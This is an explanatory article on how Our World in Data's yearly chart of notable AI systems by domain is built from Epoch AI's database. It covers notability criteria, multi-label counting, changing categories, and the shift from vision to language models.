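# Yearly Counts of Notable AI Systems by Application Domain

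## What does the chart count, and how is it made?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, maintains a public database of machine learning models, which are programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The entries run from 1950 to the present. Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as heavy citation, high training cost or wide use. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts and research on long-run global trends, turns the notable models into a chart titled "Domain of notable artificial intelligence systems, by year of publication". The chart shows how many notable systems were published each year in each domain, or broad field, such as language, vision, games and biology. Our World in Data uses "system" to mean what Epoch calls a "model".

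The chart gives every system equal weight, regardless of its size, cost or capability, although those qualities may have helped make it notable. For example, Theseus, a maze-solving mechanical mouse from 1950, counts as much as a chatbot with a hundred million users. Theseus is an early entry in a sister chart from Our World in Data, *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*.

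### From 123 systems to 3,731

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) built the database for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to measure growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than to count systems. They needed a list of important systems with a compute figure for each, so they collected 123 "milestone" systems from literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most-cited papers of top conferences and suggestions from individuals. A reasonable sample is enough to fit a growth curve, but a yearly count by domain needs a more complete list because every missing system lowers the count.

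Later that year, in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied the number of parameters in 238 notable models. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and a reader can usually work out how many a model has from a paper's description of it. Compute is harder to estimate, which probably explains part of the difference between the two lists.

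The database then grew beyond the research papers. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a collection drive announced in autumn 2023 aimed to add 1,000 systems, and in January 2024 the group replaced its Google Sheet with Airtable, an online database service. The database launched on a new "Data on AI" page in June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In July 2025 Epoch expanded the documentation, which had covered only notable models, to cover every model in the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives a total of 3,545 models as of 13 June 2026, while its *Records* gives an undated total of 3,731.

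Most of those 3,731 models are not in the chart, because only 1,128 of them (30%) have a notability criterion next to their name. The other 2,603 include models that Epoch's researchers found while researching other topics; Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions algorithmic progress and AI for biology. The database is about thirty times the size of the 2022 list, but the notable models in it are only about nine times as many. Even the ninefold figure slightly overstates the growth, since the 2022 list's 123 systems were the milestone systems for which the researchers had a compute figure, and the 1,128 need not have one.

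### One record's route to the chart

Epoch adds new rows from a weekly automated search for recent releases and from models its staff find themselves. Its worked example in *Records* is the row for Llama 2-70B, a language model from Meta. The row lists the publication date as 18 July 2023, the domain as "Language", and four criteria under notability: historical significance, significant use, high citations and training cost. Any one of the four would have been enough to include the model in Epoch's downloadable file of notable models.

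Our World in Data fetches that file about once a month, according to the metadata for its chart *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025). Its code then counts the models by year and domain. Llama 2-70B adds one to the 2023 count for language, regardless of its four criteria and its three narrower "task" labels (language modeling, text generation, question answering).

Some of the dates are approximate. Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month and 1 July when it knows only the year, so neither convention changes the year in which a system is counted. A system announced in December and released in January could count toward either year, because Epoch AI defines the date as that of publication, announcement or release without ranking the three. Thirteen of the 3,731 models have no date at all, so no year's count could include them.

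A family of related models usually counts once. For example, Meta released Llama 2 in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In such cases, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute, and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. Without this rule, a developer that published one model in ten sizes would add ten systems to the count.

The domain label takes the most judgement. Epoch's staff choose it from a fixed list. *Records* describes a flowchart for choosing a model's tasks but no comparable procedure for choosing its domain. It notes only that domains are "fairly high-level" and that "Language" covers many different tasks. About 98% of the models have at least one domain label, and 73 have none.

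The chart's definitions come from Our World in Data, not from the people who chose the labels. Language systems translate text, respond to it or detect emotion in it. Vision systems recognise what is in an image. Speech systems recognise or produce spoken language, while audio covers sound more generally, including music. Game systems play games, as AlphaGo plays Go, and recommendation systems suggest films or products. Biology systems analyse biological data, for instance in drug discovery. Robotics systems control machines. Image generation systems make pictures, often from a written description, and video systems analyse or produce footage. Multimodal systems take in more than one type of data, such as text and images, and GPT-4 is the usual example. Mathematics is also a category but has no definition in the January 2026 metadata, though an earlier description mentions symbolic calculation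 and theorem proving.

These definitions overlap. A program that turns a sentence into a picture clearly belongs under image generation, but arguably also under vision, language or multimodal. According to the metadata, a system's domain is the area in which it is "primarily" designed to operate, which suggests one label per system, but a system can fall under several.

In the last step, Our World in Data moves systems from any domain with fewer than ten into "Other". The current wording doesn't specify the period over which the ten are counted. An older version of the rule used the total since 1950, and the current one almost certainly does too, because a cutoff of ten per year would empty most categories in most years. It is also unclear whether a system labelled with two small domains counts once or twice in "Other".

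### Systems with several labels

According to the chart's notes, a system with several labels counts once under each of them, so the domain counts can add up to more than the number of systems.

Take an invented year with five notable systems. One is a language system, one a vision system and one a biology system. Each of the other two has three labels: multimodal, language and vision. Leaving the ten-system rule aside, the chart would show this:

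| Domain | Count in the chart | Share of the five systems | Share of the nine entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| Vision | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| Multimodal | 2 | 40% | 22% |
| Biology | 1 | 20% | 11% |

The counts add up to nine for five systems because a system can be counted in more than one domain. Language applies to three of the five systems (60%) and makes up three of the nine entries (33%). The 33% is a share of entries, so it would be false to say that "language accounted for a third of notable AI systems that year."

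The two shares differ by a fixed factor. Write $N$ for the number of systems in a year, $n_d$ for the number that have label $d$, and $\bar{k}$ for the average number of labels per system. The total number of entries is $N\bar{k}$, so

$$\text{share of entries} = \frac{n_d}{N\bar{k}} = \frac{\text{share of systems}}{\bar{k}}.$$

In the example $\bar{k}$ is 9/5, or 1.8, and 60% divided by 1.8 gives 33%.

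Percentages of entries can mislead when $\bar{k}$ changes from one year to the next. Suppose the same mix of five systems appears again a year later, except that the two multimodal ones now also generate images and get a fourth label for it. The entries rise from nine to eleven, and language falls from 33% of entries to 27%, although it is still present in three of the five systems. A reader of the percentages would think language was declining, when the only change was that two systems had gained an ability. Developers have been combining text, images and sound in single models, so shares computed from the real chart are likely to drift in this way.

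Readers also can't work out the total number of systems from the chart. Counts of 3, 3, 2 and 1 fit the five systems above, but they would also fit nine systems with one label each, or three systems with more than one label each. To find the total, readers have to count the rows in Epoch's file. The count for a single domain does give the number of systems in that domain, so "three notable language systems" means three systems, whatever other labels they have.

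### Changing categories

The categories have changed several times, and so has the cutoff for "Other". Both 2022 papers used four domains: vision, language, games and "Other". In April 2024, a related Our World in Data page that used the same data, *Share of notable AI systems by domain*, had a "Drawing" category and a cutoff of five systems. By June 2024, Our World in Data had raised that page's cutoff to ten, replaced "Drawing" with "Image generation" and written descriptions for eighteen domains. The January 2026 metadata have thirteen categories, including "Other".

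| Version | Domains with their own name | A domain went into "Other" if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Vision, language, games | Fewer than 10 systems |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Vision, language, games | Fewer than 15 systems |
| Our World in Data, April 2024 | Games, language, multimodal, vision, speech, recommendation, drawing | Fewer than 5 systems |
| Our World in Data, June 2024 | Eighteen described, some perhaps still too small to show | Fewer than 10 systems |
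| Our World in Data, January 2026 | Audio, biology, games, image generation, language, mathematics, multimodal, recommendation, robotics, speech, video, vision | Fewer than 10 systems |

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of AI systems by domain* (2025), which shows running totals instead of yearly ones, already used the same thirteen categories in August 2025. The categories may have changed by the end of 2026. The last confirmed list for the yearly domain chart is from January, and a domain that has since gained its tenth system would now be listed under its own name. The chart has very probably had new data since January, because it is scheduled for monthly updates and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which draws on the same database, had data from 19 August 2026 and a further update due in September.

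Such a promotion also changes the counts for past years. Suppose nine notable driving systems, spread over thirty years, are all in "Other". When a tenth appears, the next update moves all ten to a new "Driving" category, and the count for "Other" falls in every earlier year that had a driving system. The actual classification of driving systems has changed several times. They had their own category on the Our World in Data chart of training datapoints in 2023, were in "Other" in April 2024, had a separate description that June, and had no category of their own in January 2026. "Other" is therefore close to useless for comparing two versions of the chart. In 2022 it also included multimodal and speech systems, which it no longer does.

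The 2022 papers are also hard to compare with the present chart because they assign domains differently. Villalobos and colleagues put each model in exactly one domain, so a domain's share of systems equaled its share of entries. The current chart can count a system in more than one domain, so the two shares differ. Any gap between a language share from 2022 and one computed from the 2026 entries would therefore reflect both changes in AI and the change in counting method, and the change in method could easily account for more of it.

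It is safer to compare years within one snapshot, a copy of the data from a single date, because the categories and the cutoff are then the same for 1990 as for 2025. Yearly totals also change between snapshots as Epoch adds older systems. Our World in Data keeps archived copies of its charts that it never updates, so a writer can cite the exact version behind a figure. Even within one snapshot, Epoch's staff may not have applied the labels evenly. When Epoch introduces a new label, an old record gets it only if somebody goes back and adds it. An image generator entered as a vision system in 2021 may not have received the newer image generation label since, so a rise in image generation over the years could partly reflect when the label came into use.

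## Which systems qualify as notable?

To choose systems for the chart, Epoch AI's staff first decide whether a model belongs in the database, and then whether it is notable. The conditions for entering the database are easy to meet. As of June 2026, Epoch's documentation requires reliable evidence that the model existed and mattered to machine learning. The model must also have a learning component, and someone must have actually trained it.

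Two of Epoch's worked examples, both from Marvin Minsky's early career, show how it applies the training condition. In the early 1950s, Minsky helped build the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC), a machine that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. SNARC has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and Epoch accepts it as one of the first neural learning systems. Epoch also considers Minsky's later thesis on the theory of such machines historically significant, but excludes it because it is entirely theoretical and reports no trained model.

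### Six routes to notability

A model in the database is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, meaning the best known performance on a task when the model appeared;
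- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- the judgement of Epoch's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others.

A model can qualify as notable through state-of-the-art performance if Epoch's staff have good reason to believe that it was the best in existence for "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a top score on a recognised benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare systems. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, or at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that presents the benchmark as a key result. A new benchmark that nobody else has used can therefore qualify through a single conference paper.

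If a field has no such benchmark, Epoch accepts other evidence, such as a high-quality study of user preferences. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, qualified this way. Its developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database that isn't a standalone benchmark, and Epoch found the comparison convincing.

A system can qualify as historically significant even if it was never the best at anything. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival techniques but shaped later work, and Epoch looks for evidence of that influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models. Epoch's staff can also include models that meet none of the other criteria. Epoch gives the example of a model on the Pareto frontier of cost-efficiency for an important task, meaning no other model is both cheaper and better. Epoch AI's description of the notability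 field lists five possible labels, none of them for staff discretion, so readers of the file probably can't tell which models were included this way.

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", DeepMind's 2015 paper on a system that learned to play Atari games, meets two of the criteria because it has over 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art. "Scaling scaling laws with board games", a 2021 paper, meets none. Its models were small, few papers cite it, and it studied how performance changes with scale rather than trying to set a record. Epoch AI gives its failure to meet the criteria as a reason to exclude it from the database, although most models in the database aren't notable either. The example may well predate the July 2025 expansion of the documentation.

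### The cost rule

If $C_{\max}$ is the cost of the most expensive model to date, the bar is

$$\text{bar} = \max(\$1\text{ million},\; 0.01 \times C_{\max}).$$

The cost threshold is $1 million until the record passes $100 million, and 1% of the record after that. If the record were $400 million, the threshold would be $4 million. A system that cost $3 million would have to qualify another way, even though it would have met the threshold when the record was $100 million.

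Real costs have already crossed that point. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the costliest run then known was OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million. One percent of that is $0.4 million, so the $1 million floor would have applied. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4, which would put the bar at about $4.9 million. (Epoch doesn't give the Grok 4 figure in 2023 dollars, so the exact bar may be a little different.)

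"To date" could mean up to the model's release or up to today. Llama 2-70B, for example, cost about $1.1 million to train, which was enough to qualify in 2023 but is far below the threshold after Grok 4. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still listed training cost among the model's notability criteria, so either Epoch compares each model with the record when it was released, or it doesn't remove labels later.

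The cost is an estimate that covers energy and the share of the hardware's price used up by the training run, but not salaries. Only 225 of the 3,731 models have a cost figure, so outsiders can't use the file to check whether the others meet the cost rule.

### Changes in the criteria

The rules have changed since 2022, and Epoch's own pages disagree about what they are now.

| Source | Citations | Training cost | State of the art |
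|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Over 1,000 | No criterion | Required, with few exceptions |
| Epoch AI, guide, early 2024 | Over 1,000 | No criterion | One of four routes |
| Our World in Data, chart notes, January 2026 | Over 1,000 | No criterion | Required |
| Epoch AI, documentation, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | $1 million or 1% of the record | One of six routes |
| Epoch AI, data page, November 2026 | Over 1,000 | $1 million | One of five routes |

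Sevilla and colleagues chose mainly papers that advanced the state of the art and also met a notability criterion. Taken literally, this rule would have excluded the influential but weak neural networks that Epoch now admits for their historical significance. Sevilla and colleagues found the criteria too hard to assess for systems from 2020 onward, so they made "a subjective selection" instead. The chart's notes still include all of this, so a reader who relies on them will misunderstand how a recent system qualified.

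The cost criterion probably dates from 2024. The guide, whose last listed edit is from February 2024, doesn't mention it, but Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated on 22 October, includes high training costs among the grounds for notability. The citation threshold probably rose from 1,000 to 5,000 between 30 May 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published on 30 May, still refers to 1,000 citations in a footnote.

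Neither date is firm, because outdated wording can stay on a page for a long time. Epoch AI's data page gave 1,000 citations in both July and November 2026, even though someone edited the page in between to change the definition of a "frontier" model from the top ten by training compute to the top five. The citation figure is more likely to be old text, but Epoch's staff may still use it in practice. Epoch AI's changelog has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and none of them mentions either change.

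Epoch has also not stated whether it reassessed older entries under the new rules. According to Epoch AI's guide, staff reviewed the notability column in October 2023 to find systems they had missed. Both rule changes almost certainly came after that review. The number of notable models has since grown from the 796 in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* to 1,128, but new additions could easily have outnumbered any removals.

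This matters for comparisons between years. Suppose a vision system from 2016 has 2,000 citations and no other claim to notability. If Epoch never reassessed it, it is still in the chart, but an identical system would not be added today. Older systems would then be held to a looser standard, which would favor the domains that were busiest at the time. Readers could look for such cases by searching the downloadable file for models whose only label is "highly cited" and that have between 1,000 and 5,000 citations.

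### The effect on the mix of domains

Papers in fields with many researchers, such as vision and language, can reach a citation threshold sooner because more people are there to cite them. Older papers also have an advantage because they have had more time to collect citations. At 500 citations a year, a paper reaches a threshold of 1,000 in two years but needs ten to reach one of 5,000. A good system in a small field may never reach the higher threshold, and a commercial product without a paper has nothing for researchers to cite. Only 40% of the models in the database have a citation count.

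The training cost criterion favours whichever domain companies are spending the most on, which was once games and is now language and multimodal systems. Few models have a published cost, but compute is a fair proxy. Epoch AI found in October 2024 that 198 of the 221 models known to have used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP were language models, 30 of which also handled images. The first models of that size played games. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero (2017) and $12 million for AlphaStar (2019), compared with $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3.

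Many large models don't qualify as notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that probably exceeded $10^{23}$ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. The cost criterion helps explain the gap. Llama 2-70B used about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and cost $1.1 million to train. At the same price per FLOP, a language model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP would cost only around $140,000, too little to meet the criterion.

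The threshold of one million monthly users favours products for the general public, such as chatbots, translation tools and image generators, because specialist tools have fewer potential users. Every relevant laboratory could use a protein design model and it could still fall short. Epoch's documentation doesn't explain how to count indirect users, such as people who read a weather model's forecasts. Including them would make the threshold much easier for specialist systems to meet.

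Cheaper specialist systems can qualify through state-of-the-art performance. A biology or speech model needs neither a big budget nor a big audience if it is the best at its task, and small fields can meet the criteria for a recognised benchmark. However, this criterion favours domains with more benchmarks. A domain with fifty benchmarks offers more records to break than a domain with five, so the count partly depends on how finely researchers have divided a field into tests.

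The historical significance criterion mostly affects the early decades, where it favours work that later researchers built on, especially neural networks. The effect of staff discretion is harder to guess. Sevilla and colleagues thought their own selection leaned toward large and recent models, and toward academic publications, because less information is available about closed commercial systems. The cost and use criteria, by contrast, now favour companies.

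The largest models also qualify earlier, usually as soon as they appear, because of their cost and often their performance. Epoch AI notes that a small model may have to wait for citations or users. Counts for recent years therefore favor expensive language and multimodal systems over cheap systems in every domain.

### Industry and academia

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, used a snapshot of Epoch's data from 12 February 2026. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 87 (about 92%) came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from other kinds of organisation. In the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), industry's share was nearly 90% for 2024 and 60% for 2023.

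These figures are consistent with criteria that favour expensive commercial systems, but they don't prove that the criteria caused the imbalance. Companies have far more money for training than universities do, and may simply have built most of the important models. The snapshot is also very early for academic work, because a paper from 2025 had had between one and thirteen months to collect citations, which is hardly enough time to reach 1,000, let alone 5,000.

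The classification slightly understates universities' involvement. Epoch AI's guide counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30% of its authors come from each. A model with 80% of its authors at a company and 20% at a university would presumably be classified as industry.

Industry's share jumped from 60% to nearly 90% at about the time Epoch added the cost criterion. The criterion could have caused the jump only if Epoch used it mainly for new entries, because applying it to every year should have raised industry's share in 2023 as well. How Epoch applied it is unknown.

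A better test would measure industry's share of the systems that Epoch's file labels notable only for being state of the art, since cost and popularity did not affect their selection. If that share were also around 90%, the cost and use criteria could explain little of the imbalance, but if it were much lower, they would probably explain a good deal of it.

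## How has the mix of domains changed since the 1950s?

Before 2010, there were too few notable systems for any domain to lead for long. Vision led for much of the 2010s, and language overtook it around the end of the decade. In the 2020s, multimodal, biology, image generation and video systems have become common alongside language.

The order of these changes is clearer than their size. Published breakdowns of Epoch's database are only a rough guide to the chart, because they come from different dates and often cover all the models in the database, not just the notable ones. The chart's exact yearly values are in its downloadable data.

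### Before 2010

In the snapshot that Our World in Data took on 4 January 2026, only 16 of the 30 years from 1950 to 1979 have any notable system. The last year without one is 1985. Epoch AI published a dated list of models alongside an analysis of how many processors developers use for training. This list is shorter than the full database and probably contains only notable models.

| Period | Models in Epoch AI's list | Examples |
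|---|---|---|
| 1950–1979 | 21 | Samuel Neural Checkers (games), LTE speaker verification system (speech) |
| 1980–1989 | 20 | Neocognitron (vision), NetTalk (pronouncing written English) |
| 1990–1999 | 34 | TD-Gammon (games), GroupLens (recommendation), LeNet-5 (vision) |
| 2000–2009 | 48 | Neural LM (language), Histograms of Oriented Gradients (vision) |

Only about three models a year are listed across all domains in the 1990s, so two or three papers decide which domain leads. Three of the four models listed for 1999 translate between languages and none is a vision system, but that doesn't show that the rise of language began that year. *AI Systems by Domain*, a post on a personal site about Our World in Data's running totals, dates the start of vision's boom to the 1990s, but "boom" overstates counts this small.

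A single competition could also raise a domain's count. Six of the 13 models listed for 2009 are recommendation systems, most of them from the Netflix Prize, a contest that offered $1 million for better predictions of viewers' film ratings. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a student report on Epoch's data, Malik (2026) found only 21 models in the database with recommendation as their sole label, so 2009 is a strong candidate for that domain's peak.

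### Vision and games in the 2010s

In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that classified photographs far more accurately than its rivals in the ImageNet competition. Other groups then applied similar networks to finding objects, recognising faces and outlining the parts of an image. Judging by what each system does, about 19 of the 29 models from 2015 on Epoch's list are vision systems and only three are language systems.

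Seven of those 19 systems work on faces or pedestrians, which fits the earlier point that a field with many separate benchmarks has more records to break. ResNet, a Microsoft network that made it practical to train much deeper models, appears three times in different sizes and versions, despite the usual preference for one entry per family.

Games were a smaller domain with famous results. DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari video games in 2013, and its AlphaGo defeated the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015 and the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Epoch's list has four game-playing systems from late January to early April 2016: the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, and three Atari players that built on DQN or competed with it. AlphaZero followed in 2017, and OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, in 2019. The yearly count for games probably peaked in the second half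 of the 2010s.

### When did language pass vision?

By June 2026, the balance in Epoch AI's whole database had reversed between the two periods for which it gives figures:

| Period | Language models | Vision models | Language models per vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018, deep learning only | 131 | 152 | 0.9 |
| Since 2018 | 1,801 | 536 | 3.4 |

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Epoch doesn't specify which period includes 2018, but one year could hardly change the overall mix of domains.

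The running totals narrow down the date for notable systems. According to *AI Systems by Domain*, the cumulative number of language systems passed that of vision systems in 2021. Write $L_t$ and $V_t$ for the numbers of new language and vision systems in year $t$, and $D_t$ for language's cumulative total minus vision's. Then

$$D_{2021} - D_{2020} = L_{2021} - V_{2021}.$$

Language did not lead the cumulative count at the end of 2020 but did at the end of 2021, so it must also have led among the new systems of 2021. Unless it made up its deficit from earlier decades in that single year, it was already ahead in annual counts before 2021. The lasting change of leader in annual counts most likely came between 2018 and 2020, although later additions to the database could have shifted that date.

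Computer vision still led in research publications in 2021, the year language took the lead in cumulative notable systems. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted about 30,000 publications on computer vision that year and about 15,000 on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The chart therefore doesn't measure how researchers divided their effort.

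Vision lost the lead, but its own count didn't necessarily fall. The whole database contains more than three times as many vision models from the years since 2018 as from 2010–2018. Some of that growth comes from Epoch collecting more models, but the year with the most vision models could still be in the 2020s, well after vision's share began to shrink.

The peak for language and multimodal systems is almost certainly recent and still provisional. Malik counted 520 models of all kinds from 2023, 946 from 2024 and 538 from 2025. The count may have dropped in 2025 only because Epoch had not finished entering that year's models by March 2026.

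### The mix in 2022

Stanford HAI also used Epoch's data for a breakdown of the "significant" systems released in 2022:

| Domain | Systems | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 23 | 62% |
| Multimodal | 4 | 11% |
| Drawing | 3 | 8% |
| Vision | 2 | 5% |
| Speech | 2 | 5% |
| Text-to-video | 1 | 3% |
| Games | 1 | 3% |
| Other | 1 | 3% |

The entries add up to 37. Industry produced 32 significant systems that year and academia produced three, so there were at least 35 in total. Few of them can have been assigned more than one domain in this breakdown, unlike in the current chart.

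That difference matters most for vision. If the four multimodal systems also had language and vision labels, as such systems usually do in Epoch's database today, the language count would rise from 23 to 27 and the vision count from two to six. Language's share of entries would barely change, at 60%, but vision's would more than double, from 5% to 13%.

The current chart's values for 2022 are probably higher in every domain because Epoch has added older systems since early 2023. By March 2026, its full database had 217 models from 2022, but this total isn't comparable to the earlier 37 because most of those models may not be notable. A fair comparison would use only the notable systems in the current file, assign each to a single domain, and match "Drawing" with today's image generation category. Language would very likely still lead in 2022, since its lead is wide.

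### Transformers and the rise of language

Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* attributes the shift mainly to technical advances, in particular the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The first transformer was a translation system.

Most neural language systems before it were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carried forward a running summary of what came before. Each step had to wait for the previous one, and details from early in a long text could fade. A transformer processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage together. For each token $i$ it computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The token's new representation is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens:

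$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. If the query of one token matches the key of another, the second has a large influence on the first. Our World in Data gives the sentence "The bank can ensure your money is safe". A trained model can give "money" a high weight when it processes "bank", so the new representation of "bank" reflects the financial meaning and not the side of a river. (Systems that write text one token at a time use only the earlier tokens in this average.)

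During training, a computer can calculate these averages for every position at once, which suits processors that do many calculations in parallel. Developers could therefore train on much more text in the same time. They also found that they could train a model once on general text and then adapt it to many tasks, as with Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT in 2018. Both advances would plausibly lead to more notable language systems.

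Transformers explain the timing reasonably well. Our World in Data places the start of language's rapid growth at around 2017, the year transformers were invented. According to Epoch AI, the largest language and vision models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020, after which language models pulled ahead because of transformers. Transformers were unlikely to have their full effect in their first year, so a delay of two or three years is consistent with this explanation.

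Malik describes a "sharp acceleration from 2017 onward" in the number of models, but her own table has 83 models for 2016, 79 for 2017 and 87 for 2018. The number then rises to 145 in 2019, falls to 112 in 2020 and more than doubles between 2022 and 2023. Transformers may have made this growth possible, but they can't by themselves explain the timing of the 2023 jump. By then, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had drawn money and developers into language models, and Epoch began its drive to add 1,000 systems in autumn 2023.

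There was also notable work on language before the transformer arrived in 2017. Roughly ten of the 33 models from 2014 in Epoch's list deal with language, and one of them, the translation system RNNsearch, already used a form of the weighted averaging described above. The list has only three language systems from 2015, so the count did not rise steadily.

Developers have also used transformers for vision, speech and proteins. Google's ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer, dates from 2021. The architecture alone probably doesn't explain why language gained more than vision. Language had other advantages, such as an enormous supply of text on the internet and products that millions of people could use through a chat window. The notability criteria also favour expensive and popular systems.

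A count by domain can't separate these causes. Sorting the language systems by architecture would help a little, because a rise in non-transformer language systems after 2017 would point to some additional cause. But even if the whole rise came from transformers, it would remain unclear how many language systems developers would have built without them.

### Multimodal systems and the other newcomers

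Epoch AI notes that the largest models of the 2020s, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, became multimodal, while standalone vision models never caught up with language models in training compute. Developers had added vision to language systems whose main output was still text.

This is why the language and multimodal lines can rise together: the same new models may account for both increases. Malik's table of the most common label combinations in the whole database shows how strong the overlap is. It contains 166 models labelled multimodal, and every one of them is also labelled language and vision. They make up about 10% of the language models in the table and 32% of the vision models. Most of language's growth must therefore have come from elsewhere, but vision owes a good part of its count to general-purpose models that also accept images. (The table leaves out 110 rarer combinations, so the exact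 percentages would differ in the full data.)

Biology looks much smaller among notable systems than in the full database. In the full database it is the second most common single label, with 375 models, ahead of vision's 270. Many of these were probably added because Epoch AI collected models for its research on AI for biology. The 2022 breakdown of significant systems has no biology category, and its "Other" category could include at most one biology system. Still, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became one of the best-known AI systems of any kind in 2020.

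Image generation models predate the domain's recent popularity. Epoch's list includes a 2013 model from the University of Amsterdam called "Image generation", and GANs, which train one network to make images and another to detect fakes, from 2014. The domain grew in the 2020s, when systems such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion could turn a written description into a convincing picture. Video systems developed similarly a little later. In Malik's table, 189 models are labelled image generation and 107 are labelled video. Almost half of the video models are also labelled vision.

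### Speech

Speech systems have never dominated a decade, but they appear in almost every period. IBM's speaker verification system dates from 1966, and Epoch's list includes a speech recogniser from McGill University in 1988 and a vowel classifier from the University of Washington in 1989. Speech was among the first fields to benefit from deep learning. Google's DistBelief Speech appeared in 2012, a few months after AlexNet, and several more speech systems followed in 2013 and 2014.

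In the whole database, 121 models have speech as their only label, more than twice as many as games, with 50. Speech also equalled vision in the 2022 breakdown, with two systems each. The speech count may understate the amount of work on speech, because speech and language research overlap. For example, Epoch AI classifies RNN LM, a 2010 model from Johns Hopkins University, as a language model, although its developers tested it by using it to improve speech recognition. More recently, general-purpose models have begun to process and produce speech, and the speech count may not include them.

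### Fewer game systems, better players

Stanford HAI's breakdown has only one game system for 2022. It counts new notable systems and doesn't measure how well they play, so the low count doesn't mean AI had become worse at games.

Progress can even lower the count. AlphaZero used a single method to master chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. One general program like this adds one system to the chart, where three specialised programs could have added three. Once a program plays far better than any human, another small improvement also attracts fewer citations and less attention, and researchers move on to other problems. A language model that plays chess well may have no games label. Finding out whether machines are getting better at a game would require their ratings or match results over time.

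## How much do gaps and revisions distort the counts?

Epoch's staff can count only the systems they find, and they keep finding systems for years after release. The resulting revisions are big enough to overturn conclusions about the last two or three years, but they matter less for the long-run shift from vision to language.

### How Epoch finds models

Epoch AI still finds systems from past years through the kinds of sources Sevilla and colleagues used, such as literature reviews and highly cited papers, and also checks the bibliographies of notable papers. To find new releases, its staff follow news coverage, benchmarks and announcements from leading laboratories, alongside the weekly automated search.

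Epoch tries to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and some enter only when a literature review finds them. Staff add entries almost daily, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, including older models that they have only just recognised as notable. Adding an older model raises the count for the year it came out, not the year they entered it. Counts for past years can also rise when a model that has been in the database for years passes the citation threshold, because a program updates citation counts each month from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

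New records are often incomplete, which can leave systems out of a count by domain. Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index counted 38 significant systems for 2022, but its breakdown by domain covered only 37 because one system, BaGuaLu, had no domain label.

A search that starts from leading laboratories' announcements will also miss fewer models from those laboratories than from other developers. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in the snapshot that Stanford HAI used for its 2026 edition, OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These companies may have built that many of the important models, but the search also favours them. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warned that Epoch may overlook releases from countries with less coverage, and asked readers to report missing models.

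### Uneven coverage

Epoch considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018 and fair for deep learning models in those two domains from 2010 to 2018. It thinks coverage of specialist domains, such as audio generation, is probably worse.

Even when Epoch's database covers a domain well, many of the models it records may not appear in the chart, which counts only notable systems. By June 2026, Epoch had recorded 1,801 language models since 2018. Stanford HAI's totals for 2018 to 2025 add up to only 636 notable systems across all domains, so even if all of them were language systems, about two thirds of the 1,801 would not be notable.

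The database has 215 models from before 2010. Epoch took them mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, and says coverage is thinnest outside deep learning. The early counts therefore partly reflect which systems later authors thought worth mentioning. A speech recogniser from 1985 that worked well but had little influence on later work is unlikely to be included.

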